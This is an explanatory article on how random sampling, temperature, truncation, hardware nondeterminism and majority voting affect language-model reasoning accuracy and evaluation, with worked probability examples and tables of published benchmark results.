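# Random sampling in language-model reasoning and what it means for reliability, safety testing and evaluation

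## How a language model draws an answer at random

A large language model, a program trained to continue text, calculates probabilities for what could come next. Software then makes a random choice weighted by those probabilities, a step called random sampling. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers, usually in wording and sometimes in substance. A model may solve a problem once and get it wrong a minute later, or refuse a dangerous request four times and comply on the fifth. Anyone who relies on such a system, tests its safety or measures its skill is therefore dealing with a distribution of possible answers, of which any single answer is one sample.

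### From scores to a token

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes how a model produces a single token. The network processes all the text so far (the instructions, the question and anything it has already written) and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The decoder, the part of the software that chooses tokens, then picks one and appends it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

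The raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. If zᵢ is the score of token i, the softmax gives that token the probability

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, the number that divides the scores before they become probabilities.

Suppose a model is asked how many minutes a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:05. For simplicity, assume that only three tokens could open the reply. "Subtract" has a score of 1.79, "From" has 1.10 and "Convert" has 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Other temperatures change these probabilities as follows.

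| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 1.79 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| From | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Convert | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the same operation without the scores, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are squared to give 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and each is divided by their sum of 0.46. "Subtract" was twice as likely as "From" and is now four times as likely. At T = 2, the power is a square root, and "Subtract" is only about 1.4 times as likely. The ranking of the tokens never changes, and no token's probability reaches zero.

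As the temperature T falls towards zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1. Sampling at that limit is equivalent to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Setting T = 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts a temperature of zero generally uses greedy decoding instead.

Temperature leaves one nuisance in place. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains a great many bad continuations, each very unlikely but together worth something. Aboulalaâ puts the combined share at a typical few percent. If it is 3 percent at every step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one of them, and everything written afterwards builds on the mistake. Truncation rules cut this tail off before the draw:

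- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains. With k = 2, the opening of the train answer is "Subtract" with probability 0.67 or "From" with 0.33.
- Top-p, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced under the name nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, say 0.95, and rescales those.

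The advantage of top-p is that the set grows and shrinks with the context. After "The capital of France is" one token may be enough to reach the threshold, whereas a story's opening leaves hundreds of reasonable candidates, and a fixed k will be too generous in the first case or too strict in the second. (The p in "top-p" is only a threshold and has nothing to do with the success probability p defined below.)

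Users have less control over these settings than they had a few years ago. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to a temperature of 1, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.95. Some newer models allow only the default, so users cannot request greedy decoding. Google's service ignores temperature, top-p and top-k from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and Google warns that future models will return an error if a request contains them. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* still lists deleting all three as a migration step. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted an error message indicating that the model accepts only a temperature of 1.

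### Where the randomness comes from

To draw a token, the program lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that "Subtract" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.6, "From" the stretch from 0.6 to 0.9 and "Convert" the rest. It then picks a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.72 selects "From". Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at the line. Every point is equally likely, so each token's chance of being selected equals the length of its stretch, and the model's knowledge of language affects the draw only through those lengths.

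The random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random for practical purposes. A starting value, the seed, fixes the entire sequence, so a sampled answer is repeatable in principle. Hydari and Iqbal show this step by step for two copies of a model that start from the same text and the same seed. The same text gives both copies the same probabilities, and the same generator gives them the same number, so they choose the same token. Both copies then have the same text again, and the process repeats. The first step can fail in commercial services, where hardware and serving software can slightly change the scores for identical text. This is why some variation, called nondeterminism, remains even at temperature zero.

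Under controlled conditions, a language model computes the same scores each time it is given the same text. Chance enters when a token is drawn using the resulting probabilities. Each drawn token becomes part of the text that determines all later probabilities, so one draw can affect the rest of the answer. In Hydari and Iqbal's running example, a customer-support system can look up an order or pass a case to a human, and a difference of a few tokens in what the model writes can change which it does with the same refund request.

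### From tokens to answers

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Drawing tokens one after another therefore draws a complete text from the model's distribution over complete texts, and Aboulalaâ points out that this involves no approximation. If the user has changed the temperature or truncated the tail, the draw is exact for the modified distribution. From here on, "sample" means one complete output for one question, including any reasoning.

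Two samples rarely match word for word. If the most probable token had a probability of 0.6 at every step, a sampled text would match the greedy text for the first ten tokens with probability 0.6¹⁰, about 0.006, and for the first hundred with probability below one in 10²². Final answers repeat far more often, because very different texts can reach the same answer.

Random sampling matters most for models that reason before answering. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, whether or not the user sees it. Hydari and Iqbal stress that it consists of sampled tokens like any other output. Different draws on the same problem may produce an algebraic solution, a solution by counting or a confused attempt, and some of these will reach the same answer.

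In the train example, the right answer is 85 minutes. Suppose that after opening with "Subtract", the model often treats the clock times as decimals, takes 9.40 from 11.05, gets 1.65 and reports one hour and 65 minutes, or 125 minutes. The other two openings, counting forward from 9:40 and converting both times to minutes, are less likely to lead to a wrong answer. The calculation below uses invented numbers and treats everything after the first token as one further draw with two possible results, 85 and 125.

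| Opening | Probability of the opening | Probability that it then ends in 85 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| From | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Convert | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

Summed over all the routes that lead to it, the answer 85 has a probability of 0.62, and 125 has the remaining 0.38. Greedy decoding returns the less probable answer, 125, every time, because it takes "Subtract" and then the likelier continuation (0.55 against 0.45). That is the most probable single route, at 0.33, but it is less probable than the routes to 85 combined.

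Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, write the general rule. For a question x, let y stand for a complete output and A(y) for the final answer in it. Then

P(a | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over all outputs y with A(y) = a

The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of every chain of thought that ends in it. Nobody can compute this sum for a real model, because there are too many possible chains. Aboulalaâ counts roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of just a hundred tokens, and a chain of thought can run to thousands. Researchers can instead estimate the probability by drawing samples and counting the share that end in the answer, which approaches the true probability as the number of samples grows.

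A question's success probability, p, is the chance that one sample answers it correctly. It equals the total probability of all outputs that end in a correct answer, which is 0.62 in the train example. If 13 of 20 samples are correct, the natural estimate of p is 13/20, or 0.65.

A success probability depends on the question, the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. In the train example, applying a temperature of 0.5 to both draws lowers p from 0.62 to about 0.53, a temperature of 2 gives about 0.60, and greedy decoding gives zero. Those figures follow from how the example was built, and the effect of temperature on real models has to be measured. The probability can also vary from question to question. A model that scores 62 percent on a test might have p = 0.62 on every question, or p = 1 on 62 percent of the questions and p = 0 on the others. One pass through the test gives about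 the same score either way. With enough further samples, the first model would almost certainly answer every question correctly at least once, while the second would still fail the same 38 percent.

### Combining independent samples

Computer scientists have long used procedures that rely on random numbers and are sometimes wrong. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers is a standard example. It never rejects a prime, but a single run with a randomly chosen test value accepts a composite number with a probability of at most one in four. Repetition makes the test very reliable, because the probability that ten independent runs all accept the same composite number is at most (1/4)¹⁰, less than one in a million.

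Sampling from a language model works the same way. If the model, question and settings stay fixed, each new sample uses fresh random numbers, so the samples are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. In the train example, the probability that two samples are both right is 0.62², about 0.38, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.38², about 0.14. Independence is easily lost. Reusing a seed can produce the same sample again, and a second attempt in the same conversation is generated with the first in its context. Samanta and colleagues deliberately give up independence by giving several copies of a model one another's reasoning before they answer again.

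Unlike the Miller–Rabin prime test, which has a proven error limit for every composite number, a language model has no proven minimum p on any particular question. If a model misreads a question in nine samples out of ten, the samples are still independent, but most of them are wrong in the same way. Whether repetition helps depends on p, on how the wrong answers spread out, and on how someone uses the samples.

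Majority voting returns the final answer that occurs most often among the samples. Best-of-n draws n samples and returns the one that a scoring model or a checker rates highest. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct, which is a fair standard when a wrong attempt does little harm and a right one is easy to recognise.

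## What temperature does to the accuracy of reasoning

Developers often set the temperature to zero for mathematics, code and other tasks with one right answer, because they assume the most probable text is the best. In the train example, greedy decoding followed the most probable chain of reasoning, which led to the less probable answer. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable chain, because it picks the most probable token at each step without regard to what follows.

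### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Each text that begins with A then has a probability of 0.06, while the single text that begins with B has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A because it is the more probable first token, and so produces a text almost seven times less probable than the one that begins with B.

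A lower temperature pushes the model further towards A. At T = 0.5, squaring turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling gives A a probability of 0.69. The ten endings stay equally likely, so the B text is still the most probable single text, but its probability has fallen from 0.40 to 0.31. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts would shift probability towards B. The ten A texts would get 0.0036 each, or 0.036 together, and the B text would get 0.16, which rescales to 0.82.

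| | Unchanged | Temperature 0.5 | Whole texts squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts beginning with A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Each single A text | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| The one B text | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.82 |

In general, if y is a complete text made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the two methods give it these probabilities:

Temperature: P(y) = Πₜ [ p(yₜ | earlier tokens)^(1/T) / Σᵥ p(v | earlier tokens)^(1/T) ]

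Whole texts: P(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α, summed over all possible texts y′

With α = 1/T, temperature and the whole-text formula raise the same probabilities to the same power. But temperature rescales them at every token, by a sum that depends on the text so far, whereas the whole-text formula rescales once, over all texts. Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two distributions differ. Suppose α = 2 and token A has ten continuations, each with probability 0.06. Temperature adds the probabilities and then squares the total, which gives A a weight of (10 × 0.06)² = 0.36. The whole-text formula squares each probability before adding, which gives 10 × 0.06² = 0.036. Compared with the whole-text formula, temperature therefore favours tokens with many unlikely continuations over tokens with a few likely ones.

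Karan and Du expect the second kind of sharpening to suit reasoning, because a token can be probable overall even when each of its continuations is improbable and muddled. Whether it raises accuracy depends on which answers the endings give. If the ten endings after A are ten wordings of the correct answer, squaring the probabilities of whole texts cuts the probability of that answer from 0.6 to 0.18. In the train example, an exponent of 2 lowers the success probability from 0.62 to 0.58. An exponent of 4 lowers it to 0.47, making the wrong answer more probable than the correct one.

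### Drawing from the sharpened distribution

Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from such a distribution without computing the sum over all possible texts. Their program writes a text in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block it makes ten attempts at revision. It picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts the new version with a probability of min(1, R), where

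R = [ p(new)^α × q(old | new) ] / [ p(old)^α × q(new | old) ]

Here p is the model's probability for a version, and q is the chance that the rewriting step turns one version into the other. The sum over all texts appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so it cancels out. With enough revisions, the output follows the sharpened distribution exactly. Ten revisions per block is a compromise between exactness and computation, and Karan and Du estimate that even ten requires 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

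They tested this "power sampling" with α = 4 on one small instruction-tuned model and on base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no later training in reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The last row shows the same model after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards answers a checker accepts.

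| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Karan and Du emphasise that sampling alone comes close to the results of training. Power sampling scored 25.2 points higher than ordinary sampling on MATH500, but lowering the temperature, which needs no extra compute, accounted for 19.4 of those points.

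Later work has mostly found the remaining gain to be smaller. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the same power sampler on three other base models and compared it with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The gain on the same 500 problems was 2.35 to 3.50 points. On two years of AIME, a much harder American school competition with 30 problems a year, power sampling had no consistent advantage over ordinary sampling and did not meaningfully beat greedy decoding. With the larger of the two models tested on AIME, it scored below both.

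Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether these programs sample from the sharpened distribution. In Karan and Du's version, two drafts differ so much in probability that the program nearly always keeps the likelier one. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster alternative, which grows a population of partial texts and periodically copies the promising ones. It matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 partial texts and found that the final texts all came from only six distinct beginnings.

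A cruder competitor to *Power-SMC* generates 16 texts and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and duplicates them. On MATH500 it scored 70.0 percent with the base model Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6 for *Power-SMC*, and the two tied at 76.9 with the instruction-tuned version. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from discarding improbable drafts, and little from the exact shape of the sharpened distribution.

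Matching the sharpened distribution more closely can even do harm. Talwar and colleagues trained models to produce it directly. The instruction-tuned Qwen model improved to 78.4 percent, but the base model collapsed into very short outputs. Each extra token lowers a text's probability, so a distribution that favors probable texts also favors short ones. The approximate samplers avoid this problem only because they never reach the sharpened distribution.

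Sharpening can also make majority voting less accurate. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) replaced ordinary samples with power-sharpened ones (α = 4) in schemes that combine several outputs, mainly by voting. Scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points, even though the total probability of correct outputs had often risen. For example, suppose the right answer has probability 0.40, the most common wrong answer has 0.25, and scattered errors make up the rest. If sharpening raises the first two to 0.48 and 0.45, a single sample is more likely to be right, but the right answer's expected lead in a vote shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03.

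### How much the temperature setting matters

The large effect of a low temperature in Karan and Du's table belongs mostly to base models. Talwar and colleagues compared unsharpened sampling with a temperature of 0.25 on three models, with top-k and top-p switched off:

| Model | MATH500, unsharpened | MATH500, T = 0.25 | GPQA Diamond, unsharpened | GPQA Diamond, T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 39.0 | 63.1 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
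| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 73.1 | 75.4 | 35.9 | 35.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, instruction-tuned | 38.9 | 41.7 | 29.1 | 29.4 |

A plausible reason is that later training has already concentrated the distribution, so changing the temperature has less effect. The long tail of bad tokens probably matters too, since a low temperature suppresses it almost completely and these runs had no truncation rule. But temperature can still have a large effect on an instruction-tuned model. Karan and Du's low-temperature setting raised Phi-3.5-mini's HumanEval score from 21.3 to 58.5 percent.

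For recent models at ordinary settings, the effect of temperature on accuracy is usually hard to detect. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran four open models at temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 factual questions, with everything else held fixed. The questions concern facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and a complete answer has to give both versions. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, or five questions, and no change was statistically significant. This is good evidence that temperature has little effect on recall, but weaker evidence about long calculations, where an early token can change the rest of the solution.

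Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, did test hard mathematics. They gave Grok-4.1, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, 39 olympiad-level problems at four temperatures. At each temperature they used two prompts, with the model's internal reasoning on and off, and drew one answer per combination. That makes 156 answers per temperature:

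| Temperature | Correct out of 156 | Correct out of 78 with reasoning on | Correct out of 78 with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 42 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 46 | 43 | 3 |

Salah and Muneer conclude that moderate temperatures work best overall and that developers should tune temperature and prompt together. Their data don't support either conclusion. Between temperatures 0 and 0.7, the total number of correct answers differs by only one. The tuning advice rests on differences such as 23 against 21 correct out of 39, and random sampling alone can shift such counts by about three. They also report that reasoning multiplies accuracy by 6 at temperature 0 and by 14.3 at temperature 1. Nearly all of that difference arises because the number of correct answers without reasoning fell from seven to three. With reasoning on, which is how people would use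 the model on such problems, accuracy was flat.

Zhang and colleagues' AIME results slightly favour greedy decoding, which equalled or beat sampling at temperature 0.6 in all four comparisons. With Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 problems, for example, greedy decoding scored 16.7 percent and sampling scored 10.0 percent. But the greedy score comes from a single run on 30 problems, so one problem changes it by 3.3 points, and a second set of samples scored 12.5 percent.

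A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps explain why using the same temperature for every token is crude. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then generated answers with the base model, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4 percent of positions and gave an accuracy of 18.4 percent. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough alone to give 13.2 percent.

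They also kept that opening and used the untrained model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, which amounts to setting the temperature to zero where the choice matters most. This gave only 14.7 percent. Most of the improvement came from choosing different tokens at a few decisive points, while a lower temperature makes the model choose the tokens that were already most likely more often.

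### Loops

A well-documented drawback of low temperature is that the model may get stuck repeating itself. Holtzman and colleagues described this for methods that always look for the most probable text. Once a passage has appeared twice, a third appearance becomes more likely, and greedy decoding continues the cycle for as long as the repeating token remains the most probable.

Temperature strongly affects how long a model stays stuck in a loop. Suppose a model is repeating a 50-token passage and, at T = 1, has a 1 percent chance of breaking off at each token. The probability that it is still looping after ten more rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. At T = 0.5, the chance of breaking off falls to about one in 10,000 per token, and the probability that the model is still looping after ten rounds rises to about 95 percent. At T = 0, it loops until it reaches its length limit.

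*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) measured looping in models compressed from sixteen bits per parameter to about two. Compression reduces the resources needed to run a model but makes it less stable. The benchmark appears to be MATH-500, the same 500 problems, because the scores at temperature 0.6 match those reported for MATH-500 elsewhere in the paper.

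| Compressed model | Temperature | Correct (%) | Looping (%) | Reached length limit (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6 | 28.8 | 26.2 | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0 | 18.0 | 13.2 | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0 | 94.6 | 98.0 | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2 | 90.2 | 93.4 | 28,814 |

The larger model's gain of 4.4 points amounts to 22 problems in a single run, which could be due to chance. The fall in looping, from 144 problems to 90, is much less likely to be due to chance, and it also made the average answer more than a quarter shorter. The smaller model performed poorly at both temperatures, but a program that detected repeated phrases raised its accuracy from 17.2 to 74.2 percent. If the model had produced an answer before the loop, the program returned that answer. Otherwise, it started again with the uncompressed model.

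It is less clear how far this carries over to uncompressed models. The uncompressed 32-billion-parameter model solved 93 percent of the problems at a temperature of 0.6, but Alimaskina and colleagues did not report its score at zero. Developers of reasoning models evidently take the risk seriously. Qwen's developers recommend 0.6, and DeepSeek's documentation for its R1 model, as Salah and Muneer note, recommends 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent endless repetition. Power sampling has the same problem because it also favors probable texts. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME runs, it raised the share of outputs ending in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 percent, and the share without a final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 percent.

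### Different temperatures for different problems

Temperature can affect which questions a model solves even when average accuracy barely changes. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) tested four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, drawing 1,024 samples per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. It counted a question as solved if at least one sample was correct. Average accuracy per sample was nearly the same at every temperature, but the models solved different questions at different temperatures. Pooling samples from all temperatures solved 7.3 percentage points more questions on average than sampling at 0.6 alone.

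The comparison is uneven because the pooled result uses twelve times as many samples. Some of the apparent differences between temperatures are also consistent with chance. For instance, two of 1,024 samples solved one AIME problem at T = 0.7, and none did at T = 0.9. If the true success probability were 2/1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 samples would still contain no correct answer about 13 percent of the time.

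Wu and colleagues ran one fairer test. They drew 13,312 samples per question from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 at a single temperature, and this solved no more problems than 1,024 samples had. Some of the additional samples reached the right final answer, but GPT-5, which they used to check the reasoning, classified these as guesses. Spreading samples over several temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems. This supports their claim, but it is based on very little data.

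Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured the effect in much finer detail. They tested four models on code, mathematics and puzzles about what people believe, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. As temperature varies, the probability of answering a question correctly almost always has a single peak. At temperature zero the model always gives the same answer, so the probability is either 1 or 0. If it is 1, it falls as the temperature rises. If it is 0, as in the train example, it rises to a maximum at some positive temperature and then falls.

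How much mixing temperatures helps depends on how far apart the questions' best temperatures are and how much success drops between them. Suppose two questions each get 20 samples. The first has a success probability of 0.10 per sample at a low temperature and 0.01 at a high one, and these probabilities are reversed for the second. Using one temperature for all 20 samples solves a question with an average probability of 0.53, while taking ten samples at each temperature raises this to 0.68. If the lower success probability is 0.06 instead of 0.01, the averages are 0.79 and 0.81, so splitting the samples makes little difference.

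Real questions resemble the second case more than the first. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible division of samples among temperatures and found that it beat any one fixed temperature by about 10 percent for at least some numbers of samples. Much of that advantage disappeared when they allowed the single temperature to change with the number of samples. Harder questions share fewer good temperatures, as Wu and colleagues had suggested, but the overlap shrinks only slowly with difficulty. Spreading samples evenly over temperatures did slightly worse than using a well-tuned single temperature, so it remains a reasonable choice when tuning is impractical.

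All of this depends on having a checker that can spot one correct sample among many. Without such a checker, solving a problem in two of 1,024 attempts is of little use.

### Who can still set the temperature

Users of several commercial models can no longer apply these findings. Google's recent Gemini models ignore the temperature setting, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject requests with a non-default temperature. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only when the user has set the reasoning effort to "none". Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can still set the temperature freely.

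Before Google removed the temperature setting, its guide to Gemini 3 recommended leaving it at 1, because lower values could cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. This is consistent with the measurements on compressed models and with Qwen's and DeepSeek's advice to stay above zero. But in Orly and colleagues' profiles, questions peak at very different temperatures, and a model answers many of them most reliably at or near zero, so 1 may not be best for every task.

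Losing control of the temperature matters little to a typical user who asks one question and gets one answer, since accuracy barely depends on temperature across much of the usual range. It matters more to researchers and testers, who can't spread samples over several temperatures, raise the temperature to get more varied attempts, or check whether a result, such as a refusal, holds at other temperatures. New scores are also harder to compare with older published ones, many of which used greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature was a poor way to reduce noise in scores, because it changes the quantity being measured, but it did let testers approximately reproduce an output.

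### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

The reproduction was only approximate because the scores themselves can vary. Computers store the numbers in a neural network with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which it would round to 1,010.

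A language model performs a huge number of such additions for each token. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The order of additions for one user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that are nearly tied for most likely. Greedy decoding then picks the other token, and the model generates the rest of its answer from a different text.

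Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

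That difference is harmless, but in a long chain of thought the same mechanism can change the final answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran models with greedy decoding while varying the batch size and the type and number of graphics chips. The accuracy of one reasoning model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, varied by up to 9 percent, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. Two published scores could therefore differ by that much because of hardware and batch size alone.

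Yuan and colleagues reduce the problem by doing the arithmetic at 32-bit precision. This makes rounding errors far smaller and near-ties much less likely to flip, but it takes more computation and memory than the usual 16 bits. Horace He and colleagues rewrote the core routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, after which all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In their speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs, the first version of the fix took 55, and an improved version took 42. Identical output therefore takes about 60 percent longer, and only the server's operator can decide whether to accept the delay.

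## Taking a majority vote over several samples

In majority voting, a program sends the same question to a model several times at a temperature above zero and returns the most common final answer. The method relies on variation between samples, because identical outputs would all repeat the same mistakes. It needs no verifier, reward model or further training, but the answers must be in a form that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters.

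Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published the method in 2023 under the name self-consistency. They reasoned that a hard problem often has several valid solutions, which all end in the same answer, while mistaken solutions tend to end in different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result. PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.5 percent of the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark with a single chain of thought, and 74.4 percent with a vote over 40 samples.

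### Why voting works

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p = 0.6. A vote over five samples is right if at least three of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three and which four samples are right. With 25 samples the probability rises to 0.85, and with 101 samples to 0.98. The Marquis de Condorcet made the same argument about juries in 1785.

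The chance of a wrong vote shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, n. For p above one half and odd n, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

P(vote is wrong) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

This bound halves with every 35 additional samples at p = 0.6, and with about every two at p = 0.9. It is loose, however, and for 101 samples at p = 0.6 it gives an error of 13 percent, while the true error is about 2 percent.

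With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need half of the votes. As Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Slim-SC*, point out, p only has to exceed the probability of every single wrong answer. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 and fourteen wrong answers have 0.05 each. Any one sample is probably wrong, but among 100 samples the right answer gets about 30 votes and each wrong answer about five. If q is the probability of the most common wrong answer and there are m wrong answers in all, the bound becomes

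P(vote is wrong) ≤ m × exp(−n(p − q)²/2)

The exponential term depends on the square of the lead p − q, so a lead one fifth as large needs 25 times as many samples to produce the same term. In the earlier power-sampling example, sharpening reduced the lead to one fifth of its original size, from 0.15 to 0.03.

Voting also helps in the train example, where greedy decoding always returns the wrong answer. Each sample gives the right answer with probability 0.62, so a majority vote over 25 samples returns it with probability 0.89.

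### Why voting fails

The vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. If a single sample has a 0.4 chance of being right on a question with two possible answers, a majority vote over five samples lowers that chance to 0.32, and a vote over 25 lowers it to 0.15.

Most benchmarks contain questions of both kinds. Take 100 two-answer questions, of which 60 have p = 0.7 and 40 have p = 0.3:

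| Samples in the vote | Chance on each of the 60 | Chance on each of the 40 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 54.0 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 56.7 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 59.7 |
| Very many | 1 | 0 | 60.0 |

Voting raises the score by six points but worsens the results on 40 questions. On those 40, a single sample is right 30 percent of the time, but a large vote never is. If the proportions were reversed, with single samples right 70 percent of the time on 40 questions and 30 percent of the time on 60, voting would lower the score from 46 to 40.

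Accuracy can also rise and then fall as more samples are added to the vote. Suppose a single sample is correct with probability 0.85 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the other half. One sample scores 65 percent on average, and a vote over five scores 69 percent, because accuracy rises quickly on the easy questions and falls slowly on the hard ones. A very large vote scores only 50 percent. Chen and colleagues described this pattern in 2024 and attributed it to the mixture of easy and hard questions.

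### A count of the questions that get worse

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted the questions that voting harms on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A question counted as harmed if a vote over 64 samples had a lower expected accuracy than a single sample. The study drew 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 from each of two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions, registered the hypotheses with numerical pass marks, and then tested them on the other 151 questions.

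| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample (%) | 34.2 | 27.3 |
| Accuracy of a 64-sample vote (%) | 36.9 | 31.3 |
| Questions harmed, all 198 (%) | 56.6 | 65.7 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 49.5 to 63.6 | 59.1 to 71.7 |
| Questions harmed, 151 test questions (%) | 60.3 | 65.6 |
| Largest loss on one question (points) | 47 | 46 |
| Largest gain on one question (points) | 66 | 70 |

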